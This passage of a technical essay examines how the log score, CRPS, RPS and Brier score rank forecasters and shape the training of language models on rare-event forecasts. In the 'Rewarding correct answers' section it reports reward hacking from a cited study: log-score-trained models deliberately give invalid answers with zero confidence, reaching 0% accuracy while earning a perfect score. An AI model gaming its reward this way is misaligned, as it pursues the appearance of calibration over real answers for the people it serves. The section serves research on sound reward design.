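Buchweitz and colleagues looked for these effects in real forecasts, starting with the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state. They ranked ten leading forecasters under both scores, using forecasts made one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and March 2023. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and none ranked lower. The four with the narrowest forecasts ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS than under the log score, and again none ranked lower.

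The hub's combined forecast ranked first under both scores. SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete, whose forecasts were among the four narrowest, ranked sixth under the log score but second under the CRPS. OliverWyman-Navigator, whose forecasts were among the four widest, ranked fourth under the log score but eighth under the CRPS.

The M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which nearly 900 teams forecast retail sales, showed the same pattern. Among the 50 teams whose forecasts the organisers published, those with wide forecasts ranked higher under the log score and those with narrow forecasts ranked higher under the CRPS.

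Neither comparison provides much evidence about extremes. Forecasters in both contests submitted only quantiles, so Buchweitz and colleagues had to complete the distributions, attaching exponential tails beyond the outermost quantiles. In the Covid-19 data, the highest quantile was the 99th percentile, so when deaths exceeded it, the log score depended partly on a tail the forecaster had not supplied. The rankings also can't show which score was right, because forecasters who differed in spread surely differed in other ways.

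A test on climate models isolates the effect of spread better. Buchweitz and colleagues took summer temperature maxima from 30 models at 3,055 places and shifted each model's distribution to match the observed mean. They then replaced each spread that was too large by some factor with one that was too small by the same factor, which lowered the average CRPS penalty for all 30 models. The reverse change, from too small to too large, lowered the average log score penalty for all 30.

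When Buchweitz and colleagues shifted standardised forecasts for Covid-19 data up or down by the same amount, the log score favoured the lower ones, which is evidence against thinking of it as cautious. They attribute this result to skewed forecasts, with a long tail of high death counts and a steep drop at the low end. An exponential distribution is an extreme case because it starts abruptly at zero. Shifting the forecast up by any amount rules out the smallest outcomes and makes the expected log score infinite, while shifting it down worsens the score by only a finite amount.

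*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites these asymmetries when discussing how to score AI models that predict from tables of data. Developers who compare such models on a single score should at least check whether the top-scoring model is simply the one with the widest or narrowest forecasts.

### One surprising outcome

The log score's sensitivity to rare, large outcomes is useful when those outcomes are real, but it also lets data errors distort the fit. Suppose a record contains 1,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a typing error turns one of them into 100. Fitting a normal distribution centred on zero gives a standard deviation of 3.3 with the log score and 1.002 with the CRPS.

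The error has a similar effect on rankings. It raises the correct forecaster's average log score from 1.42 to 6.42, much worse than the 2.63 of a rival who says the standard deviation is 3. The correct forecaster's average CRPS rises only from 0.56 to 0.66, which is still better than the rival's 0.93.

Like the wild 1% of outcomes in the first example, the typing error barely affects the CRPS but strongly affects the log score. Only someone who checks the record can tell whether a huge death toll is a copying mistake or the first evidence of a heavy tail, so a developer who fits a thin-tailed model with the log score should closely examine the few cases that determine the result.

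The CRPS offers less protection than this example suggests. Bolin and Wallin compare two models that forecast two quantities. The first model is correct about the first quantity and ten times as precise as the second model. Both are badly wrong about the second quantity, expecting about 5 when the outcome is 0.5, but the second model is slightly closer. That small advantage outweighs the first model's much greater precision on the first quantity, and the second model gets the better average under both scores (1.97 against 2.02 for the CRPS, and 6.38 against 6.42 for the log score).

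Bolin and Wallin also point out that the log score isn't always more sensitive than the CRPS. When the forecast is a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, both scores grow in proportion to distance. When it is a power law, the CRPS is more sensitive. If the forecast tail has an exponent of 1.5, an outcome ten times as large adds about 5.8 to the log score but makes the CRPS about ten times as large. A single huge outcome therefore hurts a forecaster who has allowed for extremes less under the log score than under the CRPS.

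Evaluators can firmly limit the influence of extreme outcomes with Bolin and Wallin's robust CRPS, which is proper and ignores distance beyond a fixed limit. It is a poor choice for catastrophes because, with a limit of 10 million deaths, a forecast that expected a few thousand would get nearly the same score whether the pandemic killed 30 million people or 300 million.

### When the world changes after training

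Proper scores are supposed to remove any incentive to hedge, that is, to report something other than one's belief to guard against a bad score. Buchweitz and colleagues show that a forecaster who has learned the past perfectly can still gain by departing from what they learned if the future may be different.

In their setup, the forecaster knows the exact distribution of past outcomes, but its scale then changes by an unknown factor. The scale is as likely to be multiplied by a given factor as divided by it. Suppose past outcomes were normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the future standard deviation will be 2 or 0.5 with equal probability. Under the log score, the best normal forecast has a variance of 2.125, the average of the two possible variances, 4 and 0.25. The table compares this forecast with the alternatives.

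| Forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of an outcome above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Past distribution | 1 | 0.003% |
| Best normal forecast under the CRPS | 1.15 | 0.02% |
| Best normal forecast under the log score | 1.46 | 0.3% |
| Equal mixture of the two possible futures | 1.46 | 1.1% |

The CRPS rewards widening here, even though it penalizes wide forecasts more than narrow ones when the truth is fixed. In this case the forecast is fixed and the truth varies. The CRPS penalizes a forecast width of 1 twice as much when the true width is 2 as when it is 0.5, so widening the forecast reduces the larger penalty.

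When outcomes are heavy-tailed, the CRPS can favor widening the forecast more strongly than the log score does. Suppose a Pareto exponent was 1.5 in the past and will be either 0.75 or 3. The best single exponent is 1.2 under the log score and about 1.04 under the CRPS of the raw outcomes, both of which give a heavier tail than in the past. But the log score can also favor the opposite direction. If outcomes follow an inverse gamma distribution whose scale may double or halve, it rewards a forecast with all outcomes 20% smaller. Buchweitz and colleagues also show that under the quadratic score for densities, a relative of the Brier score, a forecaster of an exponential quantity should narrow the forecast.

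Calling this hedging is a little misleading, because someone who thinks the world may change believes the mixture in the last row of the table, not the past distribution. That mixture has the lowest expected loss under every proper score, including the two under which different normal distributions did best. Hedging helps when a forecaster believes a mixture but reports a single curve, or when a model reports the training record as though nothing could change.

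An AI system that forecasts catastrophes faces this problem more than most forecasters do, because new weapons, pathogens and technologies can make the historical record a poor guide. Slightly stretching the historical distribution in whichever direction the score rewards recovers only part of the missing risk. In the normal example, even the single curve that does best under the log score gives outcomes above 4 about a quarter of their correct probability. A forecaster does better by listing the ways the world might change, giving each a probability and reporting the mixture.

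## How each rule moves tail probability during training

Even a model that can represent the true distribution has to reach it in small steps, each based on one outcome or a small batch. When an outcome is rare, the log score and the RPS produce very different steps.

Neural networks that forecast ordered bins usually end with a softmax. The network computes an unrestricted number z(k) for each bin, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

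p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all bins j

Raising one bin's logit raises that bin's probability and lowers the other bins' probabilities in proportion to their current values. *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* (2020) describes the usual practice of training networks that output bin probabilities on the log score.

Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises with each logit, and moves every logit the opposite way. The log score of outcome y is −z(y) + ln Σ exp(z(j)), so its gradient on the logit of bin k is

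p(k) − 1{k = y}

For the RPS, raising z(k) changes the cumulative probability F(j) at the rate p(k)(1{k ≤ j} − F(j)). The gradient is therefore

2 p(k) Σ (F(j) − O(j)) (1{k ≤ j} − F(j)), summed over the boundaries j

Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on the same loss under another name. They liked that its gradient depends on every bin's probability. For rare events, though, the factor p(k) in front of the gradient matters most, because it makes a very small bin probability barely change, even when that bin turns out to be the right one.

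### Catastrophes and near-catastrophes

Suppose a model gives the five pandemic bins 90%, 5%, 3%, 1.9% and 0.1%. For each possible outcome, the table shows the force (the negative gradient) on the top bin's logit. A positive force raises the logit.

| Outcome | Forecast probability | Force, log score | Force, RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 thousand deaths | 90% | −0.001 | −0.0003 |
| 10 to 100 thousand | 5% | −0.001 | +0.0015 |
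| 100 thousand to 1 million | 3% | −0.001 | +0.0034 |
| 1 to 10 million | 1.9% | −0.001 | +0.0053 |
| Over 10 million | 0.1% | +0.999 | +0.0073 |

If the catastrophe happens, the force on the top bin's logit is 136 times as large under the log score as under the RPS. If a near-catastrophe with 1 to 10 million deaths happens instead, the RPS pushes that logit up and the log score pushes it down. Raising the logit alone would take most of the extra probability from the mildest bin, which is three bins away from the outcome, and move it to the top bin, which is one bin away. This improves the RPS. The log score depends only on the probability of the bin that occurred, which would fall slightly.

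After a near-catastrophe, the two rules push the top bin's logit in opposite directions, but the bin's probability rises under both. The mildest bin's logit falls the most under either rule, which frees probability for the other bins. In this example, a small step raises the top bin's probability about three times as fast under the log score as under the other rule. The opposite directions matter for parameters that affect only the top bin, such as the constant that a network adds to that bin's logit.

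Both models still converge to the true probabilities if they have enough data and can represent them. When the forecast is correct, the forces in each column average to zero when weighted by the probabilities of their outcomes. Under the log score, the average force on the top bin is its true probability minus its forecast probability. Under the RPS, frequent small downward forces after mild pandemics cancel the upward forces after worse ones. Only 3% of the total upward force comes from catastrophes and the rest comes from the three bins in between, so a model trained on the RPS learns its probability of catastrophe largely from lesser disasters.

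The RPS corrects some errors very slowly. Suppose the top bin's true probability is 1%, but the forecast gives it 0.1% and puts the missing 0.9 points in the mildest bin. The average force on the top bin is 0.009 under the log score and 0.00007 under the RPS. If the same 0.9 points were missing from the second bin instead, the force on that bin would still be 0.009 under the log score, but 0.0008 under the RPS, about twelve times as large as for the top bin. The RPS's force is weaker on the top bin because that bin starts with so little probability. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) attributes the weak tail penalty of such losses to the small differences between cumulative probabilities in the tail, but that doesn't explain this example, where the missing probability makes the cumulative probabilities wrong at all four boundaries for the top bin and at only one for the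 second.

The delay grows the further a model starts from the true probability. If the true probability of a yes/no question is 1%, a model that starts at 0.01% takes longer to reach 0.5% than one that starts at 0.1%. It needs about twice as many training steps under the log score and about ten times as many under the Brier score, whatever the step size.

Some developers combine scores. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes a small model for making quick choices, uses a weighted average of the log and Brier scores, and favours the Brier part because its penalty for rare, confident errors is bounded. The average is still proper, but its penalty is unbounded. With equal weights, if an event forecast at 0.1% occurs, the force is about 0.5, nearly all of it from the log score, so the mixture behaves much like the log score in the tail.

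### Shared parameters

Real networks compute all their logits from the same parameters, so training doesn't adjust each logit separately. Each parameter moves according to the combined gradients from every logit it affects.

As a simple case, let the logit of bin k be a fixed number plus k times a single severity parameter. Raising this parameter shifts probability towards worse pandemics. With the same forecast as before, the forces on it are:

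| Outcome | Log score | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million deaths | 2.83 | 0.604 |
| Over 10 million | 3.83 | 0.611 |

Both rules now raise the severity parameter after a near-catastrophe, and the log score's force after a catastrophe is only six times the RPS's, down from 136 times. Under the RPS, a near-catastrophe raises the parameter almost as much as a catastrophe does. This is an advantage if large and very large pandemics have the same causes. But a model with only this parameter can't make catastrophes more likely without changing the odds among all the lesser bins, so if the fixed numbers are wrong, common outcomes will largely determine its tail probability.

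Models that write numbers digit by digit have the same structure. They apply a softmax at every digit, and the gradients for all the digits update the same parameters, as *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* explains. The paper estimates the CRPS gradient without bias from a few randomly chosen thresholds. When a death toll is written with eight digits, the first digit is zero for any toll below 10 million, so first digits 1 to 9 act as the catastrophe bins. If the model gives them almost no probability, the CRPS hardly changes their logits, even after a catastrophe.

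A language model also uses the same parameters for every question, so a rare event's influence on them depends on how large its gradient is compared with those from ordinary questions. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1%, the gradient on a single yes/no logit has a size of 0.999 under the log score and 0.002 under the Brier score. For a question with a forecast of 50%, the sizes are 0.5 and 0.25. A surprising disaster therefore produces about twice the gradient of the 50% question under the log score, and less than a hundredth of it under the Brier score.

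### Reinforcement learning on a stated probability

Many language-model forecasters write their probability as text, such as "1%". Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several forecasts for the same question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, for example, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) have the model answer each question eight times, then adjust it in proportion to the difference between each forecast's score and the group's average. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to stated distributions over eight ordered bins.

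When a model writes its forecast as text, training depends on the differences in score between the forecasts it writes. The slope of the softmax at small probabilities no longer matters, because the model can write "1%" as easily as "0.1%". If all eight answers to a question are 0.1%, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question, even if the event happens. It can learn that the risk is 1% only if it sometimes writes 1% during training.

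Suppose the model forecasts 0.1% in some answers and 1% in others. As in the chemical-plant example, the lower forecast has the better log score by 0.009 when nothing happens, and the higher one by 2.3 when the event happens. If the true probability is 1%, then in 100 typical cases the lower forecast gains about 0.9 in total from the 99 without the event and loses 2.3 in the one with it. The 1% forecast scores better on average, but its advantage comes from rare, large gains, and between them training steadily pushes the model towards 0.1%.

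In a batch of 32 questions that each concern a 1% risk, there is a 72% chance that no event happens, in which case the lower forecast scores better on every question. Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps with a batch size of 32, for a total of 6,400 questions. If one question in twenty concerned a 1% risk, a run of that length would include about three such events on average, and there is a 4% chance that it would include none.

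The Brier score has the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a shock of 0.018. On an ordinary question, two model answers of 45% and 55% differ in score by 0.10, so even the shock has less influence than a routine result. Under the log score, those two answers differ by 0.20, and the shock is more than eleven times that size.

Near-catastrophes also affect stated forecasts differently under the two rules. For example, one answer could be the five-bin forecast above, and another could be the same forecast with 0.9 points moved from the mildest bin to the top bin.

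| Outcome | Gain from the higher catastrophe probability, log score | Gain, RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 thousand deaths | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| 1 to 10 million | 0 | +0.051 |
| Over 10 million | +2.303 | +0.069 |

Under the log score, both answers score the same after the near-catastrophe. Under the RPS, the answer with the higher probability of catastrophe scores better, and its advantage is almost three quarters as large as it would be after a catastrophe. RPS training therefore depends less on the rarest events, but if near-catastrophes push the model's probability of catastrophe too high, it takes many mild outcomes to correct it.

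### Rescaling the shocks away

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), removes the shocks by accident. Standard GRPO divides each answer's difference from the group's average score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group contains only the forecasts 0.1% and 1%, this division turns score differences of 0.009 and 2.3 into the same number. The model then learns from how often each forecast scores higher, not from how much higher it scores, and the 0.1% forecast scores higher 99% of the time.

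*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to search the news and forecast events, works out the general effect. With large groups, the division changes the training target from each outcome's true probability to that probability divided by the spread of scores under that outcome. The results are rescaled to total 1, and a small constant prevents division by zero. In the example, the spread is 254 times as large when the event happens, so the model trains as if a 1% risk were about 1 in 25,000.

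Ye and colleagues point out that the distortion doesn't always make forecasts more extreme, because its effect depends on how the spread when the event happens compares with the spread when it doesn't. For rare events under the log score, however, the spread is normally largest when the event happens, and the distortion lowers their forecast probability. Subtracting the group average doesn't change the average direction of training, so Turtel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both keep the subtraction in their main experiments and drop the division. Capping the size of each update, another common safeguard, can also weaken the effect of rare events on training, because the updates that exceed the cap often contain a rare event.

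### Two kinds of floor

An infinite loss would break training, so developers limit the log score. The two ways they do this look almost identical but create different incentives.

Turtel and colleagues limit the forecast before computing the score, replacing any probability below 0.1% with 0.1% and any above 99.9% with 99.9%. The loss can then never exceed 6.91. This version is still proper on yes/no questions, because a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.01% can't improve its expected score by reporting anything else. But it is no longer strictly proper. Every report from zero to 0.1% gets the same score, so training can't teach the model to distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,000 from a risk of 1 in 2 billion. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the floor also penalizes overconfidence about unlikely events less than the plain log score would.

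The other method leaves the forecast alone and limits the score, computing −ln of either the probability given to the outcome or 0.1%, whichever is larger. The maximum loss is again 6.91, but the rule is improper. A forecaster who says zero loses nothing when the event doesn't happen and only 6.91 when it does, whereas the first method scores them as if they had said 0.1%, so they lose 0.001 each time nothing happens.

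The table gives the expected loss when the true probability is 0.2%.

| Report | Plain log score | Forecast limited to at least 0.1% | Score limited at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.01481 | 0.01382 |
| 0.1% | 0.01481 | 0.01481 | 0.01481 |
| 0.2% | 0.01443 | 0.01443 | 0.01443 |
| 1% | 0.01924 | 0.01924 | 0.01924 |

Honesty is best in the first two columns, but in the last column zero is best. To find where the incentive changes, let q be the forecaster's belief and ε the floor. Reporting zero has an expected loss of −q ln ε. If q is above the floor, the honest report has an expected loss of −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Zero is better when

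q ln(q/ε) < −(1 − q) ln(1 − q)

For small q, the right-hand side is close to q, so the condition becomes ln(q/ε) < 1, or q < eε. With a floor of 0.1%, a forecaster who believes the probability is below about 0.27% gets the best expected score by reporting zero. A lower floor shrinks this range but doesn't remove it. With a floor of one in a million, the range covers probabilities below about 2.7 in a million.

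Ye and colleagues prove that the second rule is improper with a counterexample in which the belief δ is below the floor. If the event happens, the honest report and a report of zero have the same loss. If it doesn't, zero has a loss of 0 and the honest report has a loss of −ln(1 − δ), so zero is better on average by −(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). For a belief of 0.05%, that is only 0.0005 per question, but the honest report never has the lower loss. They used this floor only in a side experiment with the log score. Their main experiments used the Brier score, which needs no floor because it is bounded.

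Capping the log score rewards a model for assigning zero probability to the rare events that the score is supposed to keep it from ignoring. A developer who needs a bounded log score should therefore set a minimum forecast probability, well below the smallest risk that matters, instead of capping the score.

### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Training data also contain mistakes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, mention disputed resolutions on Polymarket and an automated system that got between 1% and 5% of question outcomes wrong. If each recorded answer has a chance η of being wrong, an event with true probability p appears in the record with probability

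η + (1 − 2η)p

When some outcomes are recorded wrongly, every strictly proper score trains a model toward the event's recorded frequency instead of its true probability p. With a 1% error rate, an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 is recorded about 1% of the time, and 99% of those records are mistakes. The updates meant to teach the model about rare events would therefore come mostly from false alarms.

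The log score heavily penalizes an honest forecaster when the record wrongly shows that a rare event happened. Someone who correctly says 0.01% loses 9.2 each time, compared with 4.6 for someone who says 1%. Under the Brier score, the losses are 1.00 and 0.98.

Paleka and colleagues show that the problem doesn't require a data set full of rare events. They imagine questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and compare a forecaster who reports them exactly with one who never goes below t or above 1 − t. The honest forecaster's expected log score is ½ + η. The cautious forecaster's is

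½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

This is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η), which is about 2% for an error rate of 1% and about 9% for an error rate of 5%. The average score improves by only 0.0002 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, but a model that learns the habit will never report a risk below 2% or 9%, respectively.

The assumption that all questions have the same error rate is doubtful for catastrophes, because nobody is likely to record a pandemic with 10 million deaths by mistake. But ordinary questions make up most training data, and a model may learn from errors in them to avoid very low probabilities, even for catastrophes.

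A developer who knows the error rate η can correct for it by applying the log score to η + (1 − 2η)p, the probability that the record will show the event. This is how Du combines a forecast with measurement error. The loss then never exceeds −ln η, and the true p has the best expected score if the assumed error rate is accurate. If the developer assumes an error rate of 1% but the records are perfect, the best report for any event with a probability below 1% is zero, the same incentive that the improper floor creates.

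### Rewarding correct answers as well

So far, the model has chosen only a probability for a fixed question. Many language models instead choose an answer and state their confidence in it, which creates another way for a score to fail. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the score of the stated confidence.

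Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, and the model reports p honestly. With the Brier score, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². It always rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. With the log score, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward from giving the best answer is zero at p = 0, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. It falls until p reaches 27% and becomes positive only above 65%. Below 65%, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. That response receives a perfect log score, and the gain in log score outweighs the lost chance of a correct answer.

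A larger bonus for correct answers reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With a bonus of 5, a deliberately wrong answer still earns a higher expected reward than the best answer when the best answer has less than about a 1.8% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus is enough for the log score, because the difference between its penalties for a correct and an incorrect answer grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero. A bounded score avoids this if the bonus is large enough. By the same argument, a bonus of 6.9 would be enough for the log score if the stated confidence had to be at least 0.1%.

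The prediction was tested on an artificial task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and guesses the next draw. The model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration was perfect. The model trained with the Brier score had an accuracy of 34.4%. Both models had been told that they could give the invalid answer, which made this strategy easy to find.

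On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of text, the log-score model did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with the Brier score. Damani and colleagues suggest that whether a model collapses depends on the data and the model's size. When they trained a model on the Brier score alone, with no bonus for correct answers, its accuracy also collapsed, falling to zero.

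This problem can arise when developers ask a model to name the most likely cause of the next catastrophe and state its confidence. Any single cause may be well below 65% likely, so a model trained on correctness plus the log score could score higher by naming an impossible one. The problem can't arise when the model forecasts a fixed event, such as a pandemic with more than 10 million deaths, because the model's answer doesn't affect whether its forecast comes true.

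## Experiments with language models

Metaculus and Prophet Arena both rank language models as forecasters, using different scores. Metaculus bases its rankings on the log score. Its peer score, for example, is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the same question.

Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets and breaks each event into yes/no markets, such as one for every team that could win the NBA championship. It reports the Brier score, calibration and the return from betting on a model's forecasts (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025). By October 2025 it had 1,367 resolved events containing 72,136 markets, or about 53 per event.

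When only one option can win, nearly all of an event's markets resolve no, so the benchmark has many low-probability questions. The Brier score barely distinguishes between low probabilities on these questions. With thirty teams, a forecaster who gives each team an equal chance averages 0.0322 across the thirty markets, and one who gives every team zero averages 0.0333. If an event's markets are thresholds instead, such as inflation above 3% and inflation above 4%, the sum of their Brier scores is the ranked probability score (RPS). The same benchmark can therefore be sensitive to distance on some events but not others.

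The choice of scoring rule already changes how forecasters rank. Ye and colleagues scored twelve forecasters on 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026, and the table shows seven of those forecasters. The Brier scores use the multi-category version. The last column gives each forecaster's log score minus the market crowd's, on questions that had a crowd forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score relative to the crowd |
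|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 0.624 | 0.364 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.653 | 0.482 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.663 | 0.530 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with BLF | 0.671 | 0.458 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 0.726 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.727 |

BLF is a procedure in which a model writes down its beliefs and revises them as it reads. It comes eighth of the twelve on the Brier score and fourth on the log score, probably because it averages four forecasts and keeps yes/no probabilities between 5% and 95%, which avoids the largest log penalties. Giving every option the same probability, which requires no knowledge, comes last on the Brier score but ties with GLM-4.5-Air and does slightly better than MiniMax-M2.5 on the log score. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so a different set of events could easily change the order in the middle of the table.

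### One model, five rules

To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, several times and changed only the rule. The questions came from news stories published between July 2024 and January 2026 and concerned events 7 to 90 days ahead in politics, economics, science and sport. For each question, the model read summaries of articles from before the forecast date, reasoned, and wrote a probability. They trained each version on 7,076 questions and tested it on another 965, which it answered five times each.

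Three of the five rules were the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), can be described by the weight ω(t) they give to users who act at a probability of t. This weight is proportional to t(1 − t)⁷ for Beta(2,8) and to t⁷(1 − t)⁷ for Beta(8,8), which puts almost all of its weight near 50%.

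Turtel and colleagues included Beta(2,8) for its emphasis on low probabilities, but its weight peaks at 12.5%, which is not low for a catastrophe. It gives every threshold below about 1.5% a smaller share of its total weight than the Brier score does. For a given relative error about a rare event, its expected penalty shrinks with the cube of the event's probability, while the Brier score's shrinks with the square. Of the five scoring rules, only the log score gives very small risks extra weight.

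| Trained on | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| (untrained) | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the mean forecast and the frequency of the event within each of ten equal-width forecast bins. AUC is the chance that a question that resolved yes got a higher forecast than one that resolved no. For comparison, a forecaster who gave every test question the overall yes rate of 28.5% would have a log score of 0.598 and a Brier score of 0.204.

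The log-trained model has the best log score and calibration error, and the Brier-trained model has the best Brier score and AUC. This is weak evidence that training on a rule produces the model that does best on that rule. The two models' Brier scores differ by only 0.0005, about a fortieth of what either gained from training. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds each, the log-trained models also had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the average AUC was the same for both. The log score separated the two groups slightly better, since the worst log-trained model (0.5184) narrowly beat the best Brier-trained one (0.5195).

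The log-trained model has the better log score in the main table, which scores each of the five answers to a question separately. If the median of the five answers is used as the forecast, the Brier-trained model from the original run does better on both scores, with a log score of 0.503 against 0.505 and a Brier score of 0.1610 against 0.1627.

### Bias, information and noise

A likely reason is that the two models make different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that splits an improvement in the Brier score into three parts. Bias is the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low overall, information is variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. The table gives each part's estimated contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

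| Trained on | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Log and Brier training each improved the score by about 10% in total. The Brier-trained model learned more about which events would happen, but its answers were noisier. Taking the median of several answers removes much of the noise, so it helps the Brier-trained model more. In a rerun with three seeds, the Brier-trained models again had more information and more noise, and they also had slightly more bias.

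The log score's heavy penalty for stray extreme answers may explain this pattern, since it strongly discourages a model from producing them. But nobody has tested that explanation, and the models differed in other ways. The log-trained model's answers averaged 454 tokens, the Brier-trained model's 1,089 and the Beta(8,8) model's 2,692, so some of the difference may come from reasoning length.

If the pattern holds for rare events, the importance of a model's noise depends on how people use its forecasts. Someone who asks a model once about the risk of a pandemic is exposed to all of its noise, while an organisation that takes the median of a hundred answers is exposed to very little and should care more about how informative the forecasts are.

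### Why the main study says little about catastrophes

In the training set, 27% of the questions resolved yes, so the typical question was far less one-sided than a question about a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that one test question in twenty concerned a 1% risk, and that a model put all of these risks at 0.1%. Its expected log score over the whole test would be worse by 0.0007, and its expected Brier score by 0.000004. The three log-trained models, which differed only in their random seed, had log scores up to 0.0088 apart. A model could therefore understate every rare risk tenfold without a noticeable change in the table.

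The calibration error is no better at detecting such a fault, because its lowest bin runs from 0 to 10%. All the trained models used low probabilities more often than the untrained one, but a bin that wide can't show whether a forecast of 1% was right or should have been 0.1%. Forecasts also had a floor of 0.1%, so even the log-trained model couldn't learn anything about smaller risks.

### Log and Brier rewards in AlphaBet

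Ye and colleagues provide a second comparison of log and Brier training, though their aim was to measure the distortion that GRPO causes when it divides by the spread of rewards. They trained GLM-4.5-Air under each score, with and without this division. The model searched a news archive before forecasting. The results cover 3,188 forecasts on the Polymarket events described above.

| Reward | Divided by the spread? | Brier score | Log score |
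|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | no | 0.673 | 1.515 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | 1.542 |
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | 2.005 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | 2.127 |

Without the division, the Brier-trained model did better on both scores, including the one it hadn't trained on, which reverses the three-seed result from Turtel and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. The log-trained model gave 13 and the Brier-trained model gave 3. Excluding them reduces the Brier-trained model's lead to about 0.01 on each score. The remaining difference is weak evidence against log training, because there was only one run per condition and the log reward was capped in a way that made it improper.

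Dividing by the spread has a much larger effect than the choice between the log and Brier rewards. With the log reward, the division worsened the Brier score by 0.092, more than six times the difference between the two rewards, and the log score by 0.585. The models still picked the right outcome about as often, but their probabilities became too extreme.

### Rewards for nearly right answers

*GPU Forecasters* tests distance-sensitive training on ordered bins, since yes/no and unordered questions can't show its effect. The model reads a small program for a graphics chip and forecasts how much faster it will run than a reference version, giving probabilities for eight speed-up ranges. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B with three different rewards, each of which gave one point if the bin given the highest probability was correct. The first gave nothing else, the second added a Brier term,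 and the third added a term that the paper calls the CRPS, which for eight bins is the RPS divided by seven.

*GPU Forecasters* reports changes relative to the untrained model. "Speed-up recovered" is how close one gets to the fastest program by running only the programs the model ranks highest. "Numerical error" is the distance between the most likely bin's speed-up and the actual speed-up.

| Reward | Speed-up recovered (points) | Calibration error | Numerical error |
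|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correct bin and RPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correct bin and Brier | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The researchers expected the distance-sensitive reward to give the better ranking of programs, but it gave the worse one. The difference of about 3 points is modest, since the untrained model's result of 82.9% had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three repeats. The improvement in calibration under the Brier reward is much clearer.

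Distance-sensitivity may not be the cause, however, because the two added terms had very different sizes. A forecast that puts everything one bin away from the truth loses a full point under the Brier term, but only a seventh of a point under the RPS term. For near misses, the bonus for the correct bin therefore made up most of the reward that included the RPS term, and the model trained on that reward ended up close to the one trained on the bonus alone. A fair test would scale the two terms to similar sizes. The RPS-trained model did have the smallest increase in numerical error, which is what a distance-sensitive reward should achieve.

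### Scoring a set of answers

A model that writes a single number each time can still express uncertainty if it answers many times. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, treat twelve answers to the same question as a forecast distribution and compute its CRPS. They reward each answer by how much the CRPS would worsen without it.

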